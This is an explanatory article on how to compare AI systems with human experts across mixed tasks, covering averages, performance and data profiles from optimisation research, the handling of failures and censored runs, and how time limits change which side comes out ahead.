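# Comparing AI with human experts across many different tasks: performance profiles, time limits and failures

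## Why is it hard to sum up how AI compares with experts on many tasks?

Researchers usually compare an AI system with human experts by giving both the same set of tasks and recording how each did. Developers use the results to show progress, safety teams use them to judge risk, and forecasters use them to estimate when AI could take over a given kind of work. The result of one task is easy to report, but the results of fifty unlike tasks have to be condensed, often to a single figure such as "0.2 times expert performance". That figure could mean that the AI system needs five times as long as an expert, completes a fifth as many tasks, or earns a fifth of the marks for its work. The same set of results can support one of these claims and contradict another.

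Here, a task is a piece of work whose result someone can check or judge, such as answering a question, fixing a bug or drafting a contract. A solver is any person or program, including an AI system, that attempts a task. The expert baseline is the human result on a task that researchers compare with an AI system's result. A time limit is the longest time that testers allow before they stop an unfinished attempt. A failure is an attempt that gives no correct result within that limit, whether the solver answered wrongly, gave up or was still working.

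Researchers must decide, for each comparison, who counts as an expert and when an attempt ends. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models plan machine-learning experiments on eight research tasks. It recruited 24 experts, had at least two attempt each task, and used the best human attempt as the expert baseline. Every attempt, human or AI, ended after 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip or 120 hours by the clock, whichever came first. The AI models were therefore compared with the strongest of two or more specialists on each task, who is harder to beat than a typical specialist.

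### How tasks differ

Tasks differ most obviously in length. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), describes Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. The fastest human teams needed two minutes for the shortest exercise and almost 25 hours for the longest, about 750 times as long. The total hours for such a set depend mostly on a few long exercises.

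The same task can also differ in difficulty for people and AI systems. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of AI agents (systems that carry out many steps on a computer by themselves), 76.3% of the tasks rated hard for people were also hard for the agents. But only 11.1% of the tasks rated easy for people were easy for the agents, and 44.4% were hard, largely because they required close perception and well-timed actions.

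Tests also measure different things, such as time, accuracy or judges' preferences, and these have no common unit. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) discusses GDPval, a test by the AI company OpenAI. Professionals compared AI work with expert work on 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations without knowing which was which. They rated the best 2025 model's output as good as the expert's or better in just under half of the tasks.

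Even a single experiment can yield two measures that grow at different rates. From one set of runs, Jaffe and Sherburn calculated how much less computing a model needed than the expert to reach the same score, and how its final score compared with the expert's regardless of computing. Among leading models, the advantage in computing has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025, while the final score relative to the expert has doubled every 14.6 months.

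### Five invented tasks, three true headlines

In the invented example below, one expert and one AI system attempt five tasks under an 8-hour limit. The last column gives the AI system's speedup, which is the expert's time divided by the AI system's time, so 2 means the AI system was twice as fast.

| Task | Expert (hours) | AI system (hours) | Faster solver | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | AI | 10 |
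| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | AI | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | AI | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | Expert | 0.67 |
| 5 | 5 | Failure | Expert | None |

The same results on five tasks can support three correct claims that give different impressions of who is better. A journalist could write "AI beats expert on most tasks", since the AI system is faster on three of the five. Another could write "Expert still more reliable than AI", since the expert solves all five and the AI system solves four. A company could advertise that its system works about 4.2 times as fast as an expert on the tasks it solves, which is the mean of its speed ratios on those four tasks (10, 4, 2 and 0.67).

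These summaries differ because each omits something that another counts. The count of wins gives the AI system the same credit for being ten times as fast on task 1 as for being twice as fast on task 3, and it treats a slow success on task 4 like the failure on task 5. The count of solved tasks ignores speed. The mean of 4.2 depends heavily on task 1 (without it, the mean falls to 2.2) and excludes task 5, so it would still be 4.2 if the AI system failed ten more tasks like task 5.

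Real results show the same pattern. In *ComponentBench* (2026), another test of agents that operate a computer, the results can fairly be described as "nearly solved" or as "much slower than a person". One set-up using the model Gemini 3 Flash passed 95.2% of the tasks, but only 56.1% within the number of steps that a person needed. Even the fastest set-up took 3.7 times as long as the human reference.

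*Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026) compares the speed of the AI agent CAI with that of human experts on 54 security challenges. CAI was 799 times as fast on the challenges labelled "very easy" but only close to parity on the harder ones. An average of these speed ratios would not accurately describe either group.

### Six benchmarks side by side

The tasks so far have all had the same kind of score, but published comparisons often put several benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks, each with its own scoring rule) on one chart. Margondai and colleagues drew such a chart, with a human bar and an AI bar for each of six benchmarks. The scores they report are below, with the source of each human score.

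| Benchmark | Human score | AI score | Source of the human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of difficult published medical cases | 20% | 82.8% | 21 general physicians, without search engines or colleagues |
| GPQA, graduate-level science questions | 65% | 87.7% | Experts with PhD-level knowledge of the subject |
| GAIA, questions for AI assistants | 92% | 15% | Human respondents |
| ARC-AGI-2, grid puzzles with unfamiliar rules | 62% | 4.9% | Share of 13,405 human attempts that succeeded |
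| TheAgentCompany, simulated office work | 100% | About 30% | Assumption |
| Household tasks for robots | 100% | 12% | Assumption |

Margondai and colleagues warn in a note that scores are not comparable across rows, and different ways of averaging them give conflicting results. The mean score is 73.2% for humans and 38.7% for AI, which puts AI at 0.53 times the human level. But dividing the AI score by the human score in each of the six rows, then averaging the results, puts AI at 1.03 times the human level. The chart gives no reason to prefer either calculation.

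The higher figure comes almost entirely from the medical row, where the AI score is more than four times the human one. But the benchmark's makers deliberately chose extreme cases, and the physicians worked without the colleagues and search engine they would normally use. That help might have raised their score of 20% and lowered the average. Margondai and colleagues assigned the two scores of 100% at the bottom of the table without measuring them, because people do such tasks routinely.

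The AI column also combines scores from different systems. The GAIA score belongs to GPT-4 with plugins in 2023, and the GPQA score to OpenAI's o3 in December 2024. Newer systems have far exceeded some of these scores. Stanford HAI reports 74.5% for GAIA by September 2025 and 84.6% for ARC-AGI-2 by February 2026. Using those two newer scores, the two calculations give 0.85 and 1.35, which are still on opposite sides of human level.

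Rescaling scores against human performance doesn't make them comparable across benchmarks. Stanford HAI plots eleven benchmarks as percentages of the human baseline, so 105% means 5% better than people. But the baseline is set by expert validators for GPQA, the best human expert for MMMU (college-level questions with pictures), and computer science students for OSWorld (an earlier test of computer use). Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance*, an older chart with data up to 2023, sets human performance at 0 and the first AI score on each benchmark at −100. A score of −50 means that AI has closed half of its original gap with humans, but the size of that gap depends on how badly the first system did.

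### Why solver researchers met the problem early

Optimisation researchers faced much of this difficulty earlier, when comparing solvers. Because solvers are programs, researchers can run every solver on every problem and collect a complete table of times and failures. At the start of the 2000s, Dolan and Moré, in *Benchmarking Optimization Software with Performance Profiles*, ran four solvers on problems from 17 applications. They stopped any run that reached 3,600 seconds and counted it as a failure. In the successful runs, a solver took up to about 1,043 times as long as the best solver on the same problem.

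Dolan and Moré found fault with each of the usual ways of condensing such a table. A few of the hardest problems can dominate totals and averages. (In the invented example, task 4 alone takes 6 of the 8.6 hours that the AI system spends on the tasks it solves.) Averaging also requires the researcher to discard every problem on which any solver failed, which puts the most robust solvers at a disadvantage. The expert, for example, gets no credit for solving task 5 in the figure of 4.2. The researcher can instead assign a penalty for each failure, but the size of the penalty is a subjective choice. Ranking the solvers on each problem stops a few problems from dominating but discards the size of each win. Dolan and Moré proposed the performance profile, a curve that shows the share of problems on which a solver comes within any given factor of the best time.

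### What every summary has to choose

Anyone who sums up mixed results chooses, knowingly or not, a reference, a time limit, a rule for failures, a type of average and a set of tasks.

The people AI is compared with need not be experts. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes using a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. When experts are used, the result depends on which ones. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), two people attempted each task, and the AI agent trailed the stronger of the two on most tasks, although neither side was consistently ahead. Those people could also use an AI coding assistant, so the baseline did not measure unaided human performance. Baseline times may also be estimates. For 96 professional tasks in *APEX-Agents* (2026), experts estimated an average of 1.70 hours, but other experts who did the tasks took an average of 1.37.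 Using the estimates would overstate an AI system's speedup by about a quarter.

Whether AI models outscore people can depend on how much time the people are given. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 20 AI models and 153 people the same questions about images. Thirteen of the models outscored people who saw each image for 80 milliseconds, but only six outscored people who read the question first and then looked for as long as they liked. Other benchmark reports often leave out the information needed to check for this effect. Of the 101 that Kang and colleagues examined, 52 had no human baseline, and only one stated a time limit for its human participants. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, reports should state how much time the human participants had and what resources they could use.

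A rule for scoring failures has to cover cases where an AI system declines a task. Two of the models that Jaffe and Sherburn tested refused one of the eight tasks, and they treated the refusals as missing data. That is reasonable in a study of ability, and the results barely changed when they scored every solver on the same seven tasks. But a study of how much finished work a customer would get has good reason to count refusals as failures.

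The average of 4.2 in the invented example is an arithmetic mean. The geometric and harmonic means of the same four speedups are both lower.

The choice of tasks may matter most. In *Realtime-Bench* (2026), a test of problems that unfold in real time, the model GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 52.2% of web tasks and people on 7.3%. In the games, people acted every 0.87 seconds on average and the AI agents every 2.9 to 11.1 seconds, so people are better suited to fast-changing play. A test with mostly web tasks would make the AI system look far superior, and adding more games would narrow or even reverse that lead. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) attribute contradictory headlines about AI and people partly to the mix of tasks and partly to the choice of people. In research on solvers, Dolan and Moré picked problems that were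 "interesting and difficult", but admitted that both criteria were subjective and that there was no consensus on how to choose problems.

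## How do optimisation researchers compare solvers on a mixed problem set?

Optimisation researchers mostly use performance profiles, which Dolan and Moré introduced in *Mathematical Programming* in 2002. Beiranvand, Hare and Lucet (2017), in *Best Practices for Comparing Optimization Algorithms*, trace the idea to a 1978 paper by Grishagin, but they credit Dolan and Moré with making it mainstream and call the profile a "gold standard". Fasano, Piermarini and Roma (2026), in *Benchmarking Optimization Algorithms with Quality Profiles and Test Set Profiles*, still describe it as a standard tool, but they want a second kind of curve alongside it to show solution quality.

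### Totals, rankings, quartiles and cut-offs

The profile was meant to replace four older kinds of summary, including the totals and rankings discussed earlier. A few hard problems can dominate a total, and a ranking ignores the size of each win.

Quartiles are the values a quarter, half and three quarters of the way up a sorted list of results. A few extreme problems can't distort them much. But Dolan and Moré saw large jumps between quartiles in their own tests, and a reader who has only the quartiles must assume a steady rise from one to the next. Some researchers had also compared the quartiles of time differences between solvers. These don't show relative size, since a ten-second lead is trivial on a problem that takes an hour but large on one that takes a second.

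Cut-offs came closest to what Dolan and Moré wanted. In 1997 Billups, Dirkse and Ferris divided each solver's time on a problem by the best time of any solver, and reported how often this ratio fell within a fixed limit. They called a solver "competitive" on a problem if it took at most twice the best time, and "very competitive" if it took at most 4/3 of the best time. Dolan and Moré liked the ratio because it preserves the relative size of a win and stops long problems from dominating, but they objected that the limits were arbitrary. In the invented example, the AI system is very competitive on three of the five tasks. Raising the limit from 4/3 to 1.5 would make it very competitive on four, because it takes 1.5 times as long as the expert on task 4. A performance profile avoids the choice of limit by giving the result for every possible one.

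### From times to a curve

The calculation starts with the performance ratio, which is a solver's time on a task divided by the best time of any solver in the comparison on that task:

r = (solver's time on the task) / (best time of any solver on the task)

A ratio of 1 means the solver was the fastest, and a ratio of 3 means it took three times as long as the fastest. Maher, Ralphs and Shinano (2021), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of (Parallel) Branch-and-bound Algorithms*, call the denominator the "virtual best", because the best times on different tasks may come from different solvers. In the invented example, a virtual solver that matched the AI system on tasks 1 to 3 and the expert on tasks 4 and 5 would finish all five in 11.6 hours, compared with 16 hours for the expert.

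A solver's performance profile, written ρ(τ) with the Greek letters rho and tau, is the share of all n tasks on which its ratio is at most τ:

ρ(τ) = (number of tasks with r ≤ τ) / n

Time is only one possible measure. *LIBOPT* (Gilbert and Jonsson, 2007) requires the measure to be a positive number that is smaller when the solver does better. The number of computing steps or the money spent would therefore work, but a mark out of 100 would first need converting because higher marks are better.

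These are the ratios in the invented example.

| Task | Best time (hours) | Expert's ratio | AI system's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | Failure |

A solver's curve goes through its ratios from smallest to largest and rises by 0.2 at each one. The AI system has three ratios of 1, so its curve starts at 0.6. It rises to 0.8 at τ = 1.5 and stays there. The expert's curve starts at 0.4 and rises to 0.6 at τ = 2, 0.8 at τ = 4 and 1.0 at τ = 10.

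```
Share of tasks
1.0 |                                 EEEEEEEE
0.8 |      AAAAAAAAAAAAAABBBBBBBBBBBBBAAAAAAAA
0.6 |AAAAAA    EEEEEEEEEE
0.4 |EEEEEEEEEE
0.2 |
0.0 |+---------+---------+---------+---------+
     1         2         4         8         16
             Factor τ (doubling scale)

A = AI system   E = expert   B = both at the same height
```

### How to read a profile

The height at the left edge, ρ(1), is the win share. Gilbert and Jonsson point out that win shares need not add up to 100%, because solvers can tie for first place and may all fail on some tasks. Both effects seem to appear in Ragonneau's *Model-Based Derivative-Free Optimization Methods and Software* (2022), which compares three solvers on 154 problems by how many times each had to evaluate the function it was minimising. NEWUOA needed the fewest evaluations on about 50% of the problems, BFGS on about 30% and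 CG on about 25%, which adds up to slightly more than 100%. When Ragonneau added a tiny amount of random noise to the function values, the shares became a little over 55%, about 20% and about 15%, or roughly 90% in all.

At the right, each curve levels off at the share of tasks solved, which is 0.8 for the AI system and 1.0 for the expert. Between the two ends, the curve's distance below 1.0 is the share of tasks on which the solver either failed or took more than τ times the best time. At τ = 2, this distance is 0.4 for the expert, who took more than twice the best time on tasks 1 and 2.

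One can also read across at a fixed height, such as 80% of the tasks. The AI system completes that share within 1.5 times the best time, and the expert within 4 times the best time.

If one solver's curve lies above another's everywhere, that solver completes more tasks within any given factor of the best time, though it is not necessarily faster on every task. This comparison is clear with two solvers, but Gould and Scott (2016) show in *A Note on Performance Profiles for Benchmarking Software* that with three or more, adding or removing one can reverse the apparent order of the others.

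Curves that cross are often more informative. In the example, the AI system is ahead until τ = 4, the two are level from 4 to 10, and the expert is ahead from 10 onwards. If a client has more work like these five tasks and needs results within three times the best possible time, the AI system is the better choice, because it meets that limit on 80% of tasks and the expert on 60%. A client who can wait ten times the best possible time, and needs everything finished, should choose the expert. Neither the AI system's mean speedup of 4.2 nor the mean time on solved tasks (2.15 hours for the AI system and 3.2 for the expert) shows that the right choice depends on how long the client can wait.

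The horizontal axis often has a logarithmic scale, as in the drawing above, where each step to the right doubles τ. Dolan and Moré needed one because their largest ratio was about 1,043. On an ordinary axis, ratios from 1 to 10 would occupy less than 1% of the width. On a doubling scale, the whole range takes just over ten steps. Dolan and Moré acknowledge that such a graph is less intuitive. Distances on it can also mislead, because the step from 1 to 2 is as wide as the step from 512 to 1,024. Beiranvand and colleagues advise researchers to draw both versions, even if they publish only one.

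### Where failures go

A failed attempt has no finishing time from which to calculate a ratio, so Dolan and Moré assign it a ratio, r_M, that is larger than that of any successful attempt. Later authors usually use infinity instead. The choice doesn't affect the curve at any τ below the assigned value, so researchers don't have to decide how many hours to assign to a failure. The failed task never adds to the solver's count but stays in the denominator, n, the number of tasks, so the curve levels off below 1.0.

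If failures were left out, task 5 would be dropped and four tasks would remain. The AI system's curve would then start at 0.75 and reach 1.0 at τ = 1.5, while the expert's would start at 0.25 and reach 1.0 at τ = 10. The AI system would be ahead at every τ below 10 and level from there on, so the graph would no longer show the expert's advantage.

A task that every solver fails also stays in the denominator. It lowers every curve in the same proportion and doesn't affect their order.

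### How far can one task move the curve?

Changing the results on a single task can change a profile's height by at most 1/n, and the proof is short. Suppose researchers rerun every solver on one task and get quite different times. Each ratio depends only on the times for its own task, so the ratios on the other n − 1 tasks stay the same. At any given τ, the rerun task adds either 0 or 1 to the number of tasks with a ratio of at most τ, and this is true both before and after the change. The number therefore changes by at most 1, and dividing by n gives

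|ρ_new(τ) − ρ_old(τ)| ≤ 1/n for every τ.

A single task can raise an average by any amount. If the AI system finished task 1 in 0.01 hours instead of 0.1, its mean speedup would rise from 4.2 to 26.7. In the profile, the expert's last step would move from τ = 10 to τ = 100, and nothing else would change.

The protection is weak with few tasks. If there are five, a single task can still move the curve by 0.2. Beiranvand and colleagues recommend at least 20 problems, which lowers the limit to 0.05, and would call a comparison on only a few problems a case study.

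Dolan and Moré's Theorem 2.1 deals with small changes on many tasks at once, such as the variation in timing between one run and the next. It states that if no ratio changes by more than ε (a small positive number), the area between the old curve and the new one is at most ε:

if |r_new − r_old| ≤ ε on every task, then ∫ |ρ_new(τ) − ρ_old(τ)| dτ ≤ ε, with τ running from 1 to infinity.

Each task contributes one step of height 1/n to the graph. If each task's ratio changes by at most ε, each step moves sideways by at most ε and sweeps out an area of at most ε/n, so the n steps together sweep out an area of at most ε.

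The theorem limits the area between the curves but not the change in height at a given τ. If a solver's ratio on every task rises from 1.99 to 2.01, the area changes by only 0.02, but the height at τ = 2 falls from 1 to 0. A claim such as "within twice the best time on 80% of tasks" is therefore less reliable than a claim about the curve's overall shape. The theorem also doesn't help when a solver finishes just inside the time limit on one run and just outside it on the next, because its ratio then jumps to the value for failures.

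### Four solvers on 44 problems

Dolan and Moré tried the method on problems in optimal control (finding the best way to steer a system over time) and parameter estimation (fitting a model to data). They made four versions of each of eleven applications, giving 44 problems. They ran the solvers LANCELOT, LOQO, MINOS and SNOPT, mostly with default settings, on the same computer under the 3,600-second limit.

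Counting wins alone would favour LOQO, which was the fastest solver on about 61% of the problems. But LOQO finished within four times the best time on only about 70% of them, roughly the same as MINOS. SNOPT had fewer wins than either, but it became much more competitive when the limit was extended to about seven times the best time, and it solved over 90% of the problems when the limit was extended beyond 40 times. Each of the four solvers failed on at least 8% of the problems.

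The best choice therefore depended on what a user needed. LOQO was the most likely to be fastest on a given problem, and SNOPT was the most likely to solve it at all. MINOS was best for a user satisfied with solving three quarters of the problems efficiently. It solved that share within 4.3 times the fastest solver's time on each problem, compared with 12.6 times for SNOPT and 13.9 times for LOQO.

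Those three factors are also the third quartiles of the solvers' ratios, and the case study shows why Dolan and Moré distrusted quartiles on their own. LOQO's median ratio was 1, against 2.4 for MINOS, so LOQO looks better at the median but much worse at the third quartile. A reader who has only LOQO's median of 1 and third quartile of 13.9 also can't tell where the ratios rise between those two points.

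The left end of these curves needs some caution because the solvers used their own rules for deciding when a solution was good enough. Dolan and Moré couldn't make these rules uniform, but thought the differences were unlikely to change times by more than a factor of two. A factor of two is small beside a ratio of 40, but it could have decided which solver was fastest on some problems.

On the full collection of 17 applications, LOQO's curve lay above the other three at every τ. It was the fastest on about 58% of the problems and solved about 87%. Dolan and Moré attribute the change partly to the added problems, which left more variables free to vary. MINOS and SNOPT were designed for problems with a modest number of free variables. LOQO also used second derivatives (information about how a function curves), which tend to help more on larger problems. SNOPT's advantage in reliability was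 therefore specific to one set of 44 problems, and Dolan and Moré warn against extending such claims beyond the test set.

### Turning the curve into a score

Competitions need a ranking, and a set of crossing curves doesn't provide one. AlgoPerf, a benchmark for algorithms that train neural networks, uses the area under each profile as the score. Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026) report its latest results, for 13 entries on nine training jobs, in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*. An entry had to train a model to a set level of performance within a time limit, and a miss counted as an infinite time. The winner, a version of the algorithm Schedule-Free AdamW, reached the target on only six of the nine jobs, which would be hard to guess from its rank alone. On five of those six, it took less than 1.25 times the best time.

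The area also depends on where the graph ends. In the invented example, the average height of the curves between τ = 1 and τ = 4 is 0.77 for the AI system and 0.53 for the expert. If the graph extends to τ = 20, the averages are 0.79 and 0.86. The expert overtakes the AI system once the graph extends past τ = 13.5. The choice of endpoint therefore affects how much slow successes count, much as the cut-offs chosen by Billups, Dirkse and Ferris did.

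### What a profile leaves out

A profile doesn't show which tasks are behind each step. Between τ = 4 and τ = 10, the AI system and the expert both have a value of 0.8 in the example, but they are missing different tasks. The AI system failed task 5, while the expert finished task 1 in an hour, which counts as too slow because the AI system took six minutes. A manager deciding how to divide work between them would need the table as well as the graph.

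Ratios also don't show how much time is at stake. Maher and colleagues give the example of one solver that takes 0.05 seconds and another that takes 0.2. Most users would consider the difference negligible, yet the slower solver gets a ratio of 4. In the invented example, the expert has a ratio of 10 on task 1 but loses only 0.9 hours, while the AI system has a ratio of 1.5 on task 4 and loses 2 hours. Maher and colleagues suggest using a different set of test problems, or adding a fixed amount to every time before dividing. Adding one hour to each time in the invented example would reduce the expert's largest ratio from 10 to 2. But researchers would also have to choose how much to add, and that choice would have a large effect here.

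A performance profile also doesn't show how close a failed attempt came to success. To test how much this mattered in AlgoPerf, Kasimbeg and colleagues relaxed every target by 12%. One version of the algorithm Muon rose from sixth place to first, because it had narrowly missed many of the original targets. Beiranvand and colleagues note that changing the definition of success can substantially change a profile. A profile comparing AI systems with human experts would be just as sensitive to the pass mark.

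In a profile of times, all successful attempts count equally, even if some produce better answers than others. Fasano and colleagues say that, to compare speed fairly, researchers leave out problems on which the solvers arrive at different solutions. This removes the cases in which one solver found a better answer. Fasano and colleagues propose adding a quality profile, which shows the share of problems on which a solver's answer comes within a given distance of the best answer found. The distance is measured as a fraction of the gap between the starting point and that best answer.

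## How do time limits change who comes out ahead?

In the invented example, the expert solves more tasks than the AI system only because the testers allow enough time. The table shows how many of the five tasks each would have solved under different time limits.

| Time limit per task | AI system | Expert | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2 | 1 | AI |
| 2 hours | 3 | 2 | AI |
| 4 hours | 3 | 4 | Expert |
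| 5 hours | 3 | 5 | Expert |
| 8 hours | 4 | 5 | Expert |

The AI system solves more tasks than the expert with a 2-hour limit, but the expert solves more with a 4-hour limit, even though each works at the same speed under both limits.

### What a stopped run shows

When testers stop an unfinished run, they learn only that the solver needed more than the time allowed. Statisticians call this censoring. If the AI system was still working on task 5 after 8 hours, it might have finished ten minutes later, or never. But a longer limit wouldn't have changed a wrong answer given after 3 hours, because that attempt had already ended. Both count as failures, so testers who may later want to raise the limit should record whether each failure was a timeout or a wrong answer.

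Leaving censored runs out of an average makes a solver look faster than it is. Entering 8 hours for task 5 raises the AI system's mean time from 2.15 hours to 3.32, and if the run was censored, the true mean must be higher still. (Penalised averages go further and enter a multiple of the limit.)

A stopped run may still have produced something useful. Maher and colleagues study branch-and-bound solvers, which gradually narrow the range in which the best possible value must lie. If a solver runs out of time, its latest range is still valid. Some tests discard such partial results. *TML-Bench* (2026), a test of data-science agents, allows 240, 600 or 1,200 seconds and marks a run that goes over as a timeout, even if the agent has already produced an answer file.

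### Cumulative profiles and data profiles

A cumulative profile shows the share of tasks that a solver has solved by each time t:

C(t) = (number of tasks solved correctly within time t) / n

The table above gives five points on each solver's curve. For the AI system, the heights are 0.4, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8. Censored runs need no special treatment, because the task counts as unsolved at every t up to the limit, where the curve ends.

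This curve shows a client how much of the work would be finished by a deadline, which a performance profile can't show because its ratios contain no hours. The profile also depends on the time limit that applied when the testers collected the times. Under a 3-hour limit, the AI system's profile would be flat at 0.6 and the expert's would rise from 0 to only 0.4, so the AI system would be ahead at every factor τ. Under the 8-hour limit, the two profiles cross.

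Results collected under one long time limit can show how most optimisation programs would do under shorter ones, because these programs work the same way whatever the limit. The same may not hold for people and AI agents, because they often plan around a deadline. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering tasks, gave models between 1/128 of a task's normal time limit and the full limit. Claude Fable 5.2 used 82 to 88% of whatever time it had, and Claude Opus 5.5 used 60 to 75%. An expert who expects to have eight hours may likewise spend the first two reading, but would work differently if given only two.

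A single limit can also be too generous for small tasks and too strict for large ones. Moré and Wild (2008), in *Benchmarking Derivative-Free Optimization Algorithms*, dealt with this by scaling the budget to the size of the problem. They were comparing solvers that search for the lowest value of a function by trying out points. Each trial, or function evaluation, may require an expensive simulation, and problems with more variables usually need more trials. Their data profile shows the share of problems solved within κ units of budget:

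d(κ) = (number of problems with evaluations used / (variables + 1) ≤ κ) / n

One unit is the number of evaluations needed to estimate the function's slope in every direction once, so a budget of 50 units allows 150 evaluations on a problem with 2 variables and 650 on one with 12. Moré and Wild offer this scaling as an illustration, and other kinds of problem may need a different one. *OWE-Bench* similarly shortens each task's own limit by the same fraction. Professional work has no obvious counterpart to the number of variables, so testers have to judge how much time to allow for each task.

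On 53 smooth problems, Moré and Wild found that the solver NEWUOA solved almost 35% within 10 units, while NMSMAX and APPSPACK each solved roughly 10%. NEWUOA needed about 20 units to solve half the problems, NMSMAX about 35 and APPSPACK about 55. With a limit of 30 units, only NEWUOA is therefore likely to solve half of them.

Performance profiles and data profiles can favour different solvers. Suppose that solver A solves four of ten problems, using 10 units on each, and solver B solves the other six, using 50 units on each. Since they never solve the same problem, every successful attempt is the best one and has a ratio of 1. The performance profiles are therefore flat at 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, so B looks better at every factor. But the data profile favours A at a budget of 30 units, because A solves four problems within that budget and B solves none. Moré and Wild use a general version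 of this example to explain a real reversal. On problems whose functions had sharp kinks, the performance profile showed NMSMAX solving more than APPSPACK, while the data profile showed APPSPACK solving more at budgets from 25 to 100 units.

Adding or removing a solver affects the other solvers' data profiles much less than their performance profiles. In Ragonneau's tests, for example, the data profiles of BFGS and CG would probably change little if NEWUOA were removed. Huang, Ragonneau and Zhang (2026) include both kinds of profile in OptiProfiler, a platform for comparing optimisation solvers.

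The range of budgets also matters to developers. Porcelli and Toint (2017), in *A note on using performance and data profiles for training algorithms*, tuned a solver by maximising the area under its data profile. When they counted only budgets up to 300 units instead of 2,000, the resulting version did visibly better at small budgets. A developer who tunes an AI system to a benchmark's time limit could gain an advantage that disappears under another limit.

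### Fixing the budget or fixing the target

Cumulative and data profiles need a rule for when a task counts as solved. On many tasks the score rises gradually with more work, so testers can either fix the budget and compare the quality of the results, or fix a target score and compare how long each solver takes to reach it.

Jaffe and Sherburn illustrate the difference with an expert who ends with a score of 1 after 40 hours of computing and an AI model that reaches 1 after 20 hours and ends at 1.5. The model's result is 1.5 times as good when the budget is fixed, and the model is twice as fast when the target is fixed. The two figures can be much further apart if progress is slow near the end, because a small gap in quality may then take many hours to close.

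The speed figure also depends on the time limit. Jaffe and Sherburn measure how long the stronger run took to reach the weaker run's final score, then compare that time with the weaker run's entire budget. Suppose the limit in their illustration had been 80 hours and the expert had made no progress after hour 40. The expert's time would still count as 80 hours, and the model would appear four times as fast. In their results, the model o1 often struggled to improve on its first solutions, and the best expert attempt needed only an estimated 7% of o1's budget to match o1's final score. That figure is low partly because o1 kept running after it had stopped improving.

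The target for solving a problem can also change. Moré and Wild count a problem as solved once a solver achieves a set share of the best improvement that any solver found within the limit, so a longer limit can make the target harder. In Ragonneau's tests, adding more random noise to the problems often made the target easier, because the best results found were worse. NEWUOA then seemed to need fewer evaluations on most of the problems it could solve, but Ragonneau warns against concluding that noise helped, since NEWUOA solved fewer problems overall.

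Comparing how long AI and humans take to reach a set standard makes sense for a software bug, which only needs to be fixed, while comparing how well they do in a set time suits a contest entry or a grant proposal with a deadline. Where neither clearly applies, plotting score against time avoids having to choose.

### People and AI systems at several limits

The best-known comparison at several time limits is RE-Bench, which the AI evaluation organisation METR published in 2024. It has seven open-ended tasks in machine-learning engineering, and 61 experts made 71 8-hour attempts at them. METR scored the starting solution as 0 and a strong reference solution as 1. With 2 hours per task, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With 8 hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the best agents.

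The experts' 2-hour score comes from partway through an attempt they had planned to last 8 hours. The 32 hours were a total across separate attempts, of which only the best counted. For the experts, that meant the best of four 8-hour attempts rather than one person working for 32 hours.

The models in RE-Bench are long out of date, but a newer study found a similar pattern over several days. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI agents with past contestants on a problem from AtCoder, a site that runs programming contests. The agents' progress levelled off within a day, while the top ten contestants kept improving for days and overtook both agents. This was a single contest, though, and the researchers ran the agents for at most 72 hours and extrapolated their curves from there. If the top ten were chosen by final rank, the comparison also favours people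 who improved late, although a second group of contestants kept improving for days too.

Cunningham (2026), in *Expenditure on Agents*, suggests that this pattern arises because agents can usually either do a task more cheaply than a person or not do it at all, so spending more on them soon stops helping. The AI system in the invented example behaves similarly, solving three tasks within 2 hours and only one more in the next 6.

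Agents sometimes keep improving as time limits get longer. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), agents write practice tasks at a suitable difficulty for another AI model. Raising the limit from 45 to 180 minutes increased Kimi K3's score from 0.184 to 0.541. The agent had to run the other model on a draft task to find out how hard it was, then adjust the task, which takes time however capable the agent is. The extra time also changed which group of tasks Kimi K3 did best on.

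Newer models also seem to make better use of long runs. Jaffe and Sherburn found that 21% of GPT-5's runs were still improving their solutions after 30 hours of computing, compared with 43% of Claude Fable 5.1's. The best model they tested, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing as the best expert attempts when 40 hours of computing were available (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). People therefore no longer lead on every kind of research task when the budget is large, and the 8-hour crossover in RE-Bench is not a general fact about AI and people.

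Other comparisons use a single limit, or none. *CO-Bench* (Sun, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested algorithm design on 36 problems, such as packing containers and scheduling aircraft landings. The human experts were the researchers themselves, who spent up to 30 minutes on each problem and could use any tool, including AI. The agent with the most wins beat them on 25 problems. It also had a slightly higher average score (0.84 against 0.80), but produced fully valid code for fewer problems (56% against 61%).

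Sun and colleagues describe this as a comparison under similar time limits, but the people had 30 minutes and the agents had 64 steps, each of which tested one candidate solution. On a faster computer, the agents would finish their 64 steps in less time. The result of 25 wins therefore applies to those two budgets and is not strictly a result at equal time. It also doesn't show who would have won if both sides had had a full day.

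*FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) instead measured how long people and agents took to build complete financial models, which are spreadsheets used for purposes such as valuing a company. The results below are for ten tasks that experts graded.

| | Human experts | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (hours) | 18.3 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Longest time on one task (hours) | 35 | 1.52 | 1.26 |
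| Average score | 77.2% | 70.9% | 61.8% |
| Models quicker to rebuild than to repair | 1 | 2 | 6 |

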